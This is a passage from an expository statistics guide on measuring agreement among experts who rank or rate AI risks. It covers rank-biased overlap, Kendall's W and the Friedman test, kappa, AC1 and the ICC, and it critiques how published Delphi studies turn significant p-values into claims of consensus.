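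Plain overlap ignores order within the lists. As Fagin and colleagues point out, two top-ten lists with the same items in reverse order would count as very close. Plain overlap also counts the item in tenth place and excludes the one in eleventh, however small the difference between them.

Rank-biased overlap avoids a sharp cut-off. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, developed it for comparing lists such as search results. Start with the top item in each list, then the top two, then the top three, and at each depth d calculate A_d, the share of items that the lists have in common. Then take a weighted average in which the weights fall with depth:

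RBO = (1 − p)(A₁ + pA₂ + p²A₃ + …)

The parameter p (not a p-value) lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the weights fall. With p = 0.5, the first three ranks have about 95% of the influence on the result, and with p = 0.9 they have about 52%. The usual version assumes that agreement beyond the end of the lists stays at its last level. If two respondents rank 24 risks identically except for swapping first and second place, their RBO at p = 0.9 is 0.90. If they swap 13th and 14th place instead, it is 0.998. Spearman's correlation is 0.999 in both cases.

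Because p can change the result so much, the analyst should choose it before seeing the data. Ties also need care. In *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) found that breaking ties by an arbitrary rule, such as document number, inflates the similarity, because tied items then fall in the same order in both lists. Breaking ties by questionnaire order would do the same in a survey. One of their solutions is to average over all possible ways of breaking the ties.

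The table shows these measures for the large panels described above, each of which ranked 24 risks. All values except W are averages over pairs of respondents.

| Panel | Kendall's W | Risk pairs in opposite order | Risks shared in top three | RBO (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random rankings | 0 | 50% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Two equal camps, opposite orders | 0 | 50% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Same top three, random below | 0.33 | 38% | 3 | 0.77 |
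| Same top half, random within halves | 0.75 | 24% | 0.75 | 0.57 |

An RBO of 0.38 is no better than chance here, so a survey should report the chance level next to the result. Which of the last two panels shows more agreement depends on the measure. A funder who can pay for work on three risks should prefer the evidence from the panel with W = 0.33, while someone who wants to cut a long list in half would learn more from the panel with W = 0.75.

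### What the verbal labels rest on

Papers often describe values of W in words. The best-known labels come from Schmidt (1997), a guide to Delphi studies that use rankings. It labels a W of 0.1 very weak agreement, 0.3 weak, 0.5 moderate, 0.7 strong and 0.9 unusually strong. Researchers designing an app to help people drink less used the same five labels in *Identification of Behavior Change Techniques and Engagement Strategies*.

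Others accept weaker agreement. Tsay, Hu and Lo (2026), in *Development of an evidence-based pressure injury prevention care bundle for home-care settings*, set W ≥ 0.30 in advance as "acceptable" agreement for their panel of Taiwanese wound-care experts, a level that Schmidt calls weak. Their W rose from 0.321 in the first round to 0.388 in the second, which correspond to average correlations of about 0.29 and 0.36. Part of the rise may not be convergence, because the number of items also fell from 31 to 28. The low threshold did little harm here, since Tsay and colleagues used separate criteria to decide which items to keep.

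The second-round value of 0.388 would be "fair" by the default setting of the R function *interpret_kendalls_w*, which uses a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 for agreement on categories. It would be "moderate" in *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, a study of Chilean organisations. *Development and analysis of quality assessment tools* requires 0.5 for "acceptable", but also states that W has no universal interpretation. All of these labels are conventions, and none is based on evidence that decisions based on a W of, for example, 0.5 turn out better than decisions based on 0.3.

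The labels also don't account for panel size. With three respondents, a W of 0.30 means an average correlation of −0.05 between pairs of rankings, so a panel could have "acceptable" agreement even though its members' rankings were, on average, slightly opposed. With 20 respondents, the same W means an average correlation of 0.26. Reporting the average correlation next to W makes this difference visible.

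W can be low even when experts almost unanimously approve of the items. In *An expert-informed framework of school conditions potentially supporting adolescent physical activity habits*, W for importance was 0.115 across 34 candidate items, although all 16 experts rated every retained item 4 or 5 out of 5. The paper correctly concludes that the experts endorsed the items without agreeing on their relative priority. When nearly every rating is a 4 or a 5, small differences determine the order. If everyone gave every item a 5, there would be no order to agree on, and the formula for W would give 0/0.

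### A confidence interval for W

A p-value for W doesn't show how precisely the survey has measured it, and for any given W above zero it shrinks as the panel grows. A bootstrap confidence interval is more useful. It estimates how much W would vary between panels by repeatedly drawing new panels from the respondents the survey already has:

1. Draw m respondents at random from the m in the panel, with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all. Keep each person's ranking whole.
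2. Calculate W for this new panel.
3. Repeat several thousand times and sort the results.
4. Take the values that cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5% as the ends of a 95% interval.

For the four respondents in the example, only 256 draws are possible, and computing W for all of them gives an interval from 0.025 to 0.925. Nearly a third of the draws leave out respondent 4. Larger panels can have wide intervals too. If 17 of 20 respondents give one order and three give the reverse, W is 0.49 and the interval runs from 0.16 to 1, or from "very weak" to beyond "unusually strong" on Schmidt's scale. Most real panels are less polarised and would have narrower intervals.

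The simple bootstrap overestimates W in small panels. Someone who appears twice in a draw agrees perfectly with their own copy, which raises W by (1 − W)/m on average. For the four respondents, W averages 0.38 across the draws, more than twice the actual value of 0.175. For 20 respondents and a W of 0.388, the increase is only 0.03. Calculating the average correlation in each draw only from pairs of different people removes this bias. The results give an interval for the average correlation. Chance agreement corresponds to a correlation of 0 whatever the size of the panel, so readers can check whether the interval includes 0.

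## Why a large panel makes weak agreement significant

Studies that report Kendall's W usually give a p-value beside it. The p-value depends as much on how many people answered as on how well they agree, yet many readers use it to judge whether the experts agree. When respondents rank 24 risks, W has to reach about 0.10 to be significant at the 5% level with 15 respondents, but only 0.006 with 272.

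### The Friedman test

The p-value for W comes from a test that the economist Milton Friedman published in 1937. Its null hypothesis is that each respondent's ranking is an independent random shuffle of the items. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) states the same null hypothesis and uses W to compare how six neural-network designs order six kinds of attack.

The test starts from the same S as W but divides it by a different number:

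χ² = 12S / (mk(k + 1))

If the null hypothesis is true, this statistic averages k − 1 and roughly follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, which gives the p-value. Combining the formula with the one for W gives

χ² = m(k − 1)W

The identity also holds with ties if both sides include the tie correction. For a given list of items, the test statistic χ² is therefore W multiplied by the number of respondents and a constant. If the panel doubles and W stays the same, χ² doubles and the p-value falls.

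The four respondents in the previous section had a W of 0.175, so χ² = 4 × 3 × 0.175 = 2.1, which is less than the average of 3 for random rankings. Without the dissenter, W is 0.78 and χ² is 7.0. The chi-square distribution is a poor approximation for three people, but we can calculate the p-value exactly by counting. We keep the first respondent's ranking fixed and go through all 24 × 24 = 576 combinations of rankings for the other two. W is at least 0.78 in 31 of these, so p = 31/576 = 0.054, and three people who mostly agree just miss the 5% threshold. A panel of 272 people can pass it even if they hardly agree.

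### The smallest significant W

For 24 risks, χ² has to exceed 35.2 to be significant at the 5% level. Dividing 35.2 by 23m gives the smallest significant W, 1.53/m.

| Respondents | Average W if all rank at random | Smallest significant W | Matching average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| 15 | 0.067 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 0.020 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 272 | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
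| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |

(272 is the panel size that Saeri and colleagues report. Their experts picked up to three risks, so that row shows what would happen if a panel of that size ranked all 24.)

In every row, the smallest significant W is 1.53 times the chance level. Readers can quickly check any published W by multiplying it by the number of respondents, which gives its ratio to the average W for random rankings. The ratio needed for significance is smaller for longer lists, falling from 1.88 for ten items to about 1.3 for 59.

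An average correlation of 0.002 is close to zero. Two respondents picked at random would disagree on the order of about 49.9% of the pairs of risks, compared with 50% if everyone ranked the risks at random.

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows only that the rankings are not all random. Suppose that 20 of the 272 respondents give the same ranking, perhaps because they work at the same institute, and the other 252 (93%) rank at random. The test would reject the null hypothesis in more than nine out of ten such panels. A high p-value does not show that the rankings are random either. If half the respondents gave one ranking and the other half gave its reverse, W would be 0 and the p-value would be 1.

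### Delphi studies that read the p-value as agreement

The misreading is easy to find in health research, where Delphi panels of about 15 experts often rate several dozen items. In *Development of health emergency response capability evaluation framework for primary health institutions*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had 15 experts rate indicators of how well local clinics could respond to an emergency. W was between 0.161 and 0.199 over two rounds, with p-values below 0.001, and they called the coordination "satisfactory". Their χ² values imply a first-round list of 59 items. With 15 experts and 59 items, any W above about 0.11 gives p < 0.001, and a W of 0.11 corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.05 between two experts' rankings. They also took a rise in W from 0.161 to 0.169 as a sign of improved coordination. The abstract reports "a unanimous positive consensus, with a 100% agreement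 rate", but the only 100% in the results for the whole panel is the questionnaire return rate.

In *Developing a competency framework for operating room nurse specialist training instructors* (Sang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), W fell from 0.157 to 0.112 between rounds. The paper describes both values as "a statistically significant level of agreement". With 27 experts and 41 items, a W of 0.112 gives a χ² of 121, three times the average for random rankings, so the significant result is unsurprising. The fall in W doesn't show that the experts came to agree less, because the list had grown from 27 items to 41.

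The identity can also reveal errors. Sang and colleagues report a χ² of 138.7 for the first round, but 27 experts, 27 items and a W of 0.157 give 110. No whole number of items reproduces the χ² for either round, whether the panel was the 27 experts who answered or the 31 invited, so at least one of the published figures for each round must be wrong.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, built the misreading into a rule. They considered disagreement acceptable if the p-value for W was below 0.05 and every item had a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 0.25. For 15 experts and the 43 items in their first-round test, the first condition requires only a W of about 0.09, or an average correlation of 0.03. The second concerns the spread of ratings on each item,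 and it is not very strict. If nine of 15 experts rate an item "very important" and six rate it "moderately important", two points lower on a five-point scale, the item passes. W ranged from 0.13 to 0.20, which the paper describes as "a high level of agreement". (The published χ² values fit 15 experts in the first round and 14 in the second, one fewer than took part each time. The software probably left out anyone who had skipped an item.)

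Meng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Development of a multidisciplinary service-delivery framework for venous thromboembolism prevention*, had 15 experts rate measures to prevent blood clots in lung cancer patients. W was between 0.249 and 0.292, with p-values below 0.001. This was more agreement than in the other three studies, but they gave the most modest description of the four, concluding that concordance was limited. They said in their methods that they would not treat significance as evidence of strong consensus, and they declined to interpret changes in W between rounds because the items had changed.

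| Study | W | Average correlation | Description in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0.161 to 0.199 | 0.10 to 0.14 | "satisfactory" |
| Sang and colleagues | 0.157, then 0.112 | 0.12, then 0.08 | "statistically significant" |
| Liao and colleagues | 0.13 to 0.20 | 0.07 to 0.14 | "high level of agreement" |
| Meng and colleagues | 0.249 to 0.292 | 0.20 to 0.24 | "limited overall concordance" |

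The misreading may persist because researchers expect the p-value to reflect the strength of agreement. *A Delphi method on the positive impact of COVID-19 on higher education* states that if W is low, "automatically, the value of p would be high". The identity shows that this is false. For example, in *Development of a complex intervention to prevent complications in patients*, 15 experts had a first-round W of 0.09 with a p-value below 0.05. In *Factors that favor or hinder the acquisition of a digital culture*, 23 experts reached consensus on one set of factors (W = 0.513) but not on another (W = 0.424). The p-value was below 0.001 for both sets, so it couldn't distinguish them.

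These frameworks can still be useful when W is low. Most of the studies were meant to determine which items to keep, and W can be low even when experts approve of nearly every item, as in the study of school conditions described earlier. *An external peer review instrument for Korean Medicine clinical practice guideline drafts* explains its own low W in the same way. But evidence that experts approve of the items has to come from the ratings themselves, not from a p-value for W.

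Second-round p-values are also hard to interpret because the null hypothesis assumes that respondents rank independently, whereas a Delphi study shows them the group's answers before they answer again. Sang and colleagues, for instance, gave their experts the mean and spread of the first-round ratings for each item. Such feedback can produce a shared order by itself, so a small p-value in round two may reflect only the influence of the feedback.

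Some papers word the result correctly. *Establishment and application of an infection prevention and control system* describes a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of agreement "beyond chance", which is all such a p-value can show. *Factors Influencing Consultant Knee Surgeons' Decision Making* treats p-values as a measure of how compatible the data are with the null model, and uses W separately to assess agreement.

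### Panels on AI governance

These examples all come from health care, except the studies of universities and of Chilean organisations. Published values of W from AI governance are hard to find. The closest example is the chatbot study by Liao and colleagues, which includes items on bias, privacy and hallucination (false statements by an AI system).

Some panels on AI governance do collect rankings. The Policy Delphi in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) had 29 European experts and included questions that involved ranking issues by importance or relevance. If all 29 ranked ten issues, a W of 0.065 would be significant, even though the average correlation between their rankings would be only 0.03. In *Responsible artificial intelligence in public health*, experts chose the three most important risks from a list, and the researchers ordered the risks by weighted scores. W in its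 standard form doesn't apply to such partial rankings, but a test of whether the choices were random would have the same weakness, because with enough respondents it would detect any shared preference, however slight.

### 7,477 pairs from 193 conclusions

A study of arguments about AI risk shows how the effective size of a very large sample can also be smaller than its nominal size. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract arguments from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, to find out whether optimists and pessimists about AI disagree mainly over facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. For each pair of opposing arguments, they compared the share of disagreements that concerned values with the share of premises that did. If the two sides were equally likely to disagree over any kind of premise, the two shares would match on average.

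On existential risk, value judgements made up 16.55% of the premises and 16.05% of the disagreements, a gap of 0.50 percentage points. Over 7,477 pairs, a t-test gives p = 0.037 for this gap, and a Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶. The gap is too small to justify changing a policy, but a reader who saw only the Wilcoxon p-value might think the finding was beyond doubt.

The two tests give such different results because the t-test concerns the average gap, while the Wilcoxon test compares ranks. It ranks the gaps by size, ignoring their sign, and then compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. The pairs averaged only 2.6 disagreements each, so many pairs probably had none about values, which makes the gap slightly negative, while a few had a large positive gap. The positive and negative gaps nearly cancel out in the average, but the many small negative gaps outweigh the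 few large positive ones in the ranks.

Both p-values are valid only if the pairs are independent, which they are not. A pair is one optimistic conclusion and one pessimistic conclusion from different speakers, each with its supporting argument. The 7,477 pairs come from 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions, so each optimistic conclusion appears in 86 pairs on average. If one speaker argues mostly about values, that argument affects dozens of pairs.

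Koçak and colleagues recognised this and based their main results on a bootstrap that resamples conclusions instead of pairs. For the gap on values, the 95% interval runs from −0.97 to −0.03 if the pairs are treated as independent, but from −3.04 to +2.23 if conclusions are resampled. The second interval is more than five times as wide and includes zero. Judging by the standard errors, the 7,477 pairs hold about as much information on this question as 250 independent pairs would. The true figure may be lower, because some speakers contributed several conclusions, which the bootstrap treats as independent.

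Larger gaps remain significant after the correction. Forecasts made up 10.7% of the premises but 25.3% of the disagreements, and the interval for that gap runs from 11.3 to 17.9 points. The result on values is less secure than the main text implies. Among root disagreements (those that don't depend on another disagreement), the share of value judgements is 5.4 points lower than among premises, and the interval excludes zero. The paper says the "same conclusions hold" across all disagreements, but the gap for values is then the half-point gap, which could easily be zero.

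A panel of 272 people has 36,856 pairs of respondents. A t-test that treated all the pairwise correlations as independent would greatly overstate the evidence, because they come from only 272 people. The Friedman test avoids this mistake by treating each respondent's ranking as a single observation.

### The literature on large samples

In *Too Big to Fail*, Lin, Lucas and Shmueli (2013) described how trivial effects become statistically significant in information systems research, where samples often exceed 10,000. They found that many papers relied on a low p-value alone to support their hypotheses. They illustrated the problem with data on more than 300,000 camera sales on eBay, and recommended reporting effect sizes and confidence intervals.

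The American Statistical Association's 2016 statement, by Wasserstein and Lazar, applies to samples of any size. Besides the warnings described earlier, it suggests methods that emphasise estimation, such as confidence intervals. It still accepts p-values, and its first principle is that they can indicate how incompatible the data are with a specified statistical model. The study of knee surgeons used them this way.

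Advice about large samples also applies to Delphi studies, even though their panels are small. If 15 experts rate 59 items, the Friedman test uses all 885 ratings, which is enough to detect an average correlation between respondents of well under 0.1.

### What the test is good for in small panels

The case for significance tests is that people easily see patterns in noise, especially when there are few respondents. W makes this worse because random rankings from a small panel produce a W well above zero on average. In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026), five evaluators compared AI-written texts on how persuasive, emotionally engaging and shareable they were. W was 0.24 for shareability and about 0.38 for the other two. Five random rankings would give an average W of 0.20, so the 0.24 may not reflect even the modest agreement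 a reader might see in it.

The researchers checked this by shuffling each evaluator's ranking 500 times. W was significantly above the shuffled values in eight of nine conditions, so they concluded that the evaluators showed "genuine agreement". That is fair if it means noise alone doesn't explain the results, but a W of 0.24 from five people corresponds to an average correlation of only 0.05 between their rankings. The researchers also point out that each evaluator saw each text only two or three times, which lowers W, so the evaluators may agree more than these figures suggest.

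Uncertainty is also large when a comparison has few items. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* compared an expert ranking of security risks in language-model applications with a ranking based on recorded incidents. For the 17 risks that it could measure in both, the weighted kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was 0.20, with a 90% interval from −0.16 to 0.57. The interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with no agreement beyond chance, which readers could miss if they saw only the 0.20. Experts ranked prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) first, but it ranked 12th in the incident data.

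A confidence interval for the average correlation does much of what the Friedman test does and also shows the size of the agreement, which is a good reason to prefer it in a panel of 50 or more. In very small panels, though, the bootstrap has too few people to draw from. An exact test like the count of 576 combinations keeps its stated error rate even with three respondents, but it is poor at detecting real agreement in panels that small. For the three respondents with a W of 0.78, p = 0.054 means only that three rankings of four risks are too little evidence to rule out chance at the 5% level.

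## Measuring agreement on ratings and categories

Kendall's W uses only the order of the items. When respondents rate each risk, or sort risks into categories such as "high" and "low", an analyst can also measure how close their answers are. Some statistics do this for one item at a time, while others measure reliability across a whole set of items, meaning how well the ratings distinguish between items given how much respondents differ.

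Reliability matters to an organisation that will use the ratings to separate severe risks from mild ones. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, points out that the one-item measures have the practical advantage of giving a separate value for each item, which shows where raters disagree.

### Closeness on one item

Suppose ten respondents rate three risks from 1 to 5. Their ratings cluster for the first risk, spread evenly across the scale for the second, and split between the two ends for the third.

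| | Clustered | Evenly spread | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number answering 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0, 0, 2, 6, 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 5, 0, 0, 0, 5 |
| Percent agreement (pairs) | 38% | 11% | 44% |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| r-wg | 0.80 | 0 | −1 |
| Van der Eijk's A | 0.70 | 0 | −1 |

All of these measures use only the people who answered the item, so gaps elsewhere in the survey don't affect them.

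Percent agreement is the share of pairs of respondents who gave the same answer. If n people answered and n_c of them chose category c, it is the sum of n_c(n_c − 1) over all categories, divided by n(n − 1). It suits categories with no order, such as types of harm. On a rating scale it can mislead, because a 4 and a 5 count as a complete mismatch, the same as a 1 and a 5. In the table, percent agreement is highest for the split panel.

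The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the answers. It works for any ordered scale and quickly shows how far apart the middle half of the panel is. It ignores everyone else, so if eight respondents give a 4 and two give a 1, it is 0.

The mean absolute deviation is the average distance of the ratings from the panel's mean, Σ|x − x̄|/n. It suits numerical ratings when readers want disagreement expressed in scale points, but O'Neill notes that values from scales of different lengths are hard to compare.

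The r-wg index compares the spread of the answers with the spread of random ones:

r-wg = 1 − s²/σ²

Here s² is the variance of the ratings, and σ² is the variance they would have if every point on the scale were equally likely. For a scale with K points, σ² is (K² − 1)/12, which is 2 for a five-point scale. The values in the table use s² calculated by dividing by n. Dividing by n − 1, as most software does, gives index values of 0.78, −0.11 and −1.22. The index is useful for comparing many items rated on the same scale, and O'Neill considers it arguably the most widely used of its kind. However, it has several weaknesses.

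The r-wg benchmark is easy to exceed because people often avoid the ends of a scale. If respondents choose at random among 2, 3 and 4 on a five-point scale, r-wg is 0.67, which *The Relationship between Psychological Safety and Management Team Effectiveness* labels "moderate agreement". *A study of validity and usability evidence for non-technical skills assessment tools*, which tested ways to assess resuscitation teams, dropped r-wg after it came out very high in every category.

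The researchers who introduced r-wg suggested resetting negative values to 0, but O'Neill warns that this loses information. Here it would give the split panel the same score as the evenly spread one.

The multi-item version of r-wg can also exaggerate agreement, because it rises with the number of items even when the spread stays the same. With a variance of 1.5 on a five-point scale, r-wg is 0.25 for one item, but the multi-item version gives 0.77 for ten items and 0.89 for 24. It treats the items as repeated measures of one thing, but ratings of different AI risks measure different things.

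The political scientist Cees van der Eijk proposed the agreement index A in 2001 for ordered scales. It is the best of these measures when a panel may be split, because on any scale it runs from −1 (half the panel at each end) through 0 (answers evenly spread) to 1 (identical answers). The lowest possible r-wg depends on the number of points on the scale; with seven, it is −1.25.

To calculate A, cut the bar chart of the answers into horizontal layers, so that within a layer each category is either empty or as full as the others. The score for a layer is

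A = U × (1 − (c − 1)/(K − 1))

where c is the number of categories in use. U is 1 if those categories are next to each other and lower if there are gaps. The overall A is the average over the layers, weighted by the number of answers in each. For the clustered risk, the bottom layer has two answers each at 3, 4 and 5 and scores 0.5. The other four answers are all at 4 and score 1, so A = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.70.

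(To find U for a layer with gaps, look at every set of three categories that has two in use and one empty. If the empty one lies outside the other two in T₁ sets and between them in T₂ sets, then U = ((K − 2)T₁ − (K − 1)T₂) / ((K − 2)(T₁ + T₂)). The split panel has T₁ = 0 and T₂ = 3, so U is −4/3 and A is −1.)

### Reliability across items

| Statistic | Formula | Data | Missing answers | When to use it |
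|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ) | Categories; a weighted version suits ordered ones | Leave out any item that either person skipped | The same two people classify every item |
| Fleiss' kappa | (P̄ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ) | Categories | Every item needs the same number of answers | Three or more people classify each item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ | Categories, ordered ratings or numbers | Any item with at least two answers counts | Some answers are missing, or one statistic must cover several types of data |
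| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | Variance between items as a share of total variance | Numbers | Simple formulas need complete data; mixed models allow gaps | The ratings are numerical, and the reliability of one respondent or of the average matters |

In Cohen's kappa, pₒ is the share of items on which two people agree. The chance level, pₑ, is the share on which they would agree if each used the categories as often as they did but assigned them without regard to the item. Multiplying the two people's shares for each category and adding up the products gives pₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

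Fleiss' kappa works the same way for larger panels. P̄ is the percentage of rater pairs that agree, averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the sum of the squares of each category's share of all answers.

Alpha is based on disagreement. Dₒ is the average disagreement between two answers to the same item, and Dₑ is the average disagreement between any two answers in the data set, regardless of who gave them or which item they concern. For categories, the disagreement is 0 if the answers match and 1 if they don't. For numbers, it is usually the squared difference.

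Researchers often use an unsuitable statistic or none. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, reviewed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no chance-corrected statistic. In about 80%, the statistic was missing, incomplete or wrong for the design, such as Cohen's kappa for a changing pool of raters. The 80% figure is less certain, because the estimates of the four raters (Caban and three language models) ranged from 61% to 84%. Caban also picked the papers to illustrate particular problems, so they may not be typical of the field.

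### How 90% agreement can give a kappa of −0.05

Suppose two respondents classify 100 risks as high or low.

| | Respondent B: high | Respondent B: low |
|---|---|---|
| Respondent A: high | 90 | 5 |
| Respondent A: low | 5 | 0 |

When one category is very common, kappa can be low despite high raw agreement, which is known as the prevalence paradox. Suppose two raters label 100 risks as high or low. They both call 90 of them high and disagree on the other ten, with each rater calling five of those high. Raw agreement is 90%, but each rater calls 95% of the risks high, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905) = −0.05, slightly worse than chance. If they had agreed on 45 high risks and 45 low ones and split the other ten in the same way, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would be 50% and kappa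 would be 0.80.

The low kappa reflects a real disagreement about which risks are low. Two people who each rate 95 of 100 risks high must agree on at least 90. These two respondents agreed on only that minimum, because each rated five risks low that the other rated high. Someone who wanted to know which risks could wait would find none that both respondents rated low.

But the value depends on very few answers. If each respondent still called five risks low, kappa would be 0.16 with agreement on just one of them and 0.58 with agreement on three. A kappa this sensitive needs a confidence interval, which an analyst can get by bootstrapping the risks.

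Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti made the best-known critique of kappa in 1990. According to Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa*, they discussed several situations in which kappa is unduly low even though raters agree almost perfectly. They also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises because two people use the categories differently. Suppose two pairs of respondents each rate 100 risks, and each pair agrees that 50 are high and 10 are low. In one pair, the 40 disagreements divide evenly, so both respondents call 70 risks high, and kappa is 0.05. In the other pair, all 40 disagreements go the same way, so one respondent calls 90 risks high and the other calls 50 high. Their kappa is 0.20, because less agreement is expected by chance.

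Alpha is 0.05 for both pairs because it pools everyone's answers before calculating chance agreement. The example also shows that alpha and Cohen's kappa can differ for two raters with complete categorical data, although *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), an otherwise useful guide to these statistics, calls them equivalent in that case. With such data, alpha is nearly the same as an older coefficient, Scott's pi, which matches Cohen's kappa only if the two raters use each category as often as each other. Alpha does not avoid the prevalence paradox, since it is also −0.05 for the respondents with 90% agreement.

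Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but, for two categories, sets the chance level at 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of "high" answers. Gwet reasons that people guess only on difficult items, so chance should account for little of the agreement when nearly all the answers are the same. With π = 0.95, the chance level is 0.095 and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.095)/(1 − 0.095) = 0.89. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) argue for AC1 in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, using three evaluators' judgements of 57 clinical trials.

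Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 2π(1 − π) is the rate at which two independent raters would *disagree*. As a result, AC1 can be high even when two people's answers are unrelated. If our two respondents had each called a random 95% of risks high, AC1 would average about 0.90, no lower than their actual 0.89.

Vach and Gerke also warn against applying the verbal labels for kappa to AC1, because AC1 is usually larger. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial"). *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged their labels were arbitrary even for kappa.

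A report should give the four counts in the table, or the 90% together with the agreement on each category, as Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended in a companion paper. Agreement on "high" is twice the number of joint "high" answers divided by all "high" answers, or 180/190 = 95%. Agreement on "low" is 0/10 = 0%. The respondents therefore agree that most risks are high, but not on which ones are low. If there is room for only one chance-corrected number, kappa is the better choice for a survey meant to set priorities, because it measures whether respondents distinguish the same risks. These respondents don't, and an AC1 of 0.89 reported alone would hide that.

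### Close ratings that don't tell items apart

The same thing can happen with numerical ratings. *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* (Tinsley and Weiss, 1975) illustrates this with three invented cases in which three judges rate the empathy of ten counsellors from 1 to 9. The table adds the average gap between two judges' ratings of the same counsellor.

| Ratings | Average gap | r-wg, from average variance | ICC for one judge |
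|---|---|---|---|
| All judges identical, using the whole scale | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Same spacing, but judges average 3, 5 and 7 | 2.7 points | 0.40 | 1.00, 0.36 or 0.18 |
| Nearly all ratings 4 or 5 | 0.8 points | 0.93 | About −0.1 |

In the bottom row, the judges' ratings of each counsellor are close, but the small differences between counsellors are no more consistent across judges than chance would produce. Tinsley and Weiss note that the counsellors may really be alike, or the judges may be using the scale badly. They suggest having the same judges rate some people who are known to differ. A survey of AI risks could do this by including a few risks that almost everyone considers minor.

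The middle row has three ICCs because there are several versions of the statistic. For one respondent, a common version is

ICC = V_items / (V_items + V_respondents + V_residual)

V_items is the variance between items, V_respondents is the variance from some people rating everything higher than others do, and V_residual is the remaining variance. This formula gives 0.36 for the judges in the middle row. They differ only in their general level, so leaving V_respondents out gives 1.00. Tinsley and Weiss's 0.18 comes from a simpler formula, meant for surveys in which different people rate each item, that does not separate differences in level from random error.

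The right version depends on how the ratings will be used. If everyone rates every item and only the order of the averages matters, an analyst can leave V_respondents out, because a severe judge lowers all the averages equally. If different people rate different items, as in the MIT survey, an item's average depends partly on who rated it, so differences in level between raters have to count as error. These differences also matter when a rating has a meaning of its own, such as "requires regulation".

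### Why the panel average looks more reliable

An ICC can describe either one respondent's ratings or the average of the whole panel. Software often reports both, as "single measures" and "average measures". For a panel of k people, the link between them is

ICC of average = k × ICC / (1 + (k − 1) × ICC)

The average is more reliable than any single respondent's rating because individual differences partly cancel out. The table shows how much averaging improves reliability for two levels of single-respondent reliability, both from the mental-health study discussed below.

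| Panel size | One respondent's ICC is 0.087 | One respondent's ICC is 0.269 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 272 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Agreement between respondents is constant within each column. The average-measure ICC approaches 1 as a panel grows, even if its members agree only slightly, for the same reason that the standard error of an average shrinks. *Organizational readiness for implementing change* gives the same warning about group averages in workplace surveys.

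The average-measure ICC is the right statistic for someone who will use only the panel's averages and wants to know whether a similar panel would produce similar ones. It flatters a large panel when a paper presents it as agreement among experts. If a paper gives only this version, readers can recover the single-respondent value:

ICC = ICC of average / (k − (k − 1) × ICC of average)

An "excellent" reliability of 0.90 for the average rating of 100 respondents corresponds to a reliability of only 0.08 for a single respondent. A survey report should give both values and state the formula used.

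### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, tested how reliable expert ratings are in mental health, where mistakes can be fatal. They wrote prompts from imaginary users with mental-health problems and collected 360 responses from four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2). Three certified psychiatrists then rated every response from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written it. The psychiatrists had a detailed rubric and had practised together for 90 minutes beforehand.

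| Factor | ICC, one psychiatrist | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors pooled | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

Boundaries had the lowest ICC of the eight factors and active listening the highest. All the single-rater values are below 0.40, the cutoff for "poor" reliability in the guidelines that Jafari and colleagues use. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises most factors to "fair". Averaging ratings from thirty psychiatrists with the same level of agreement would raise even the boundaries factor to 0.74, which is "good" under the same guidelines.

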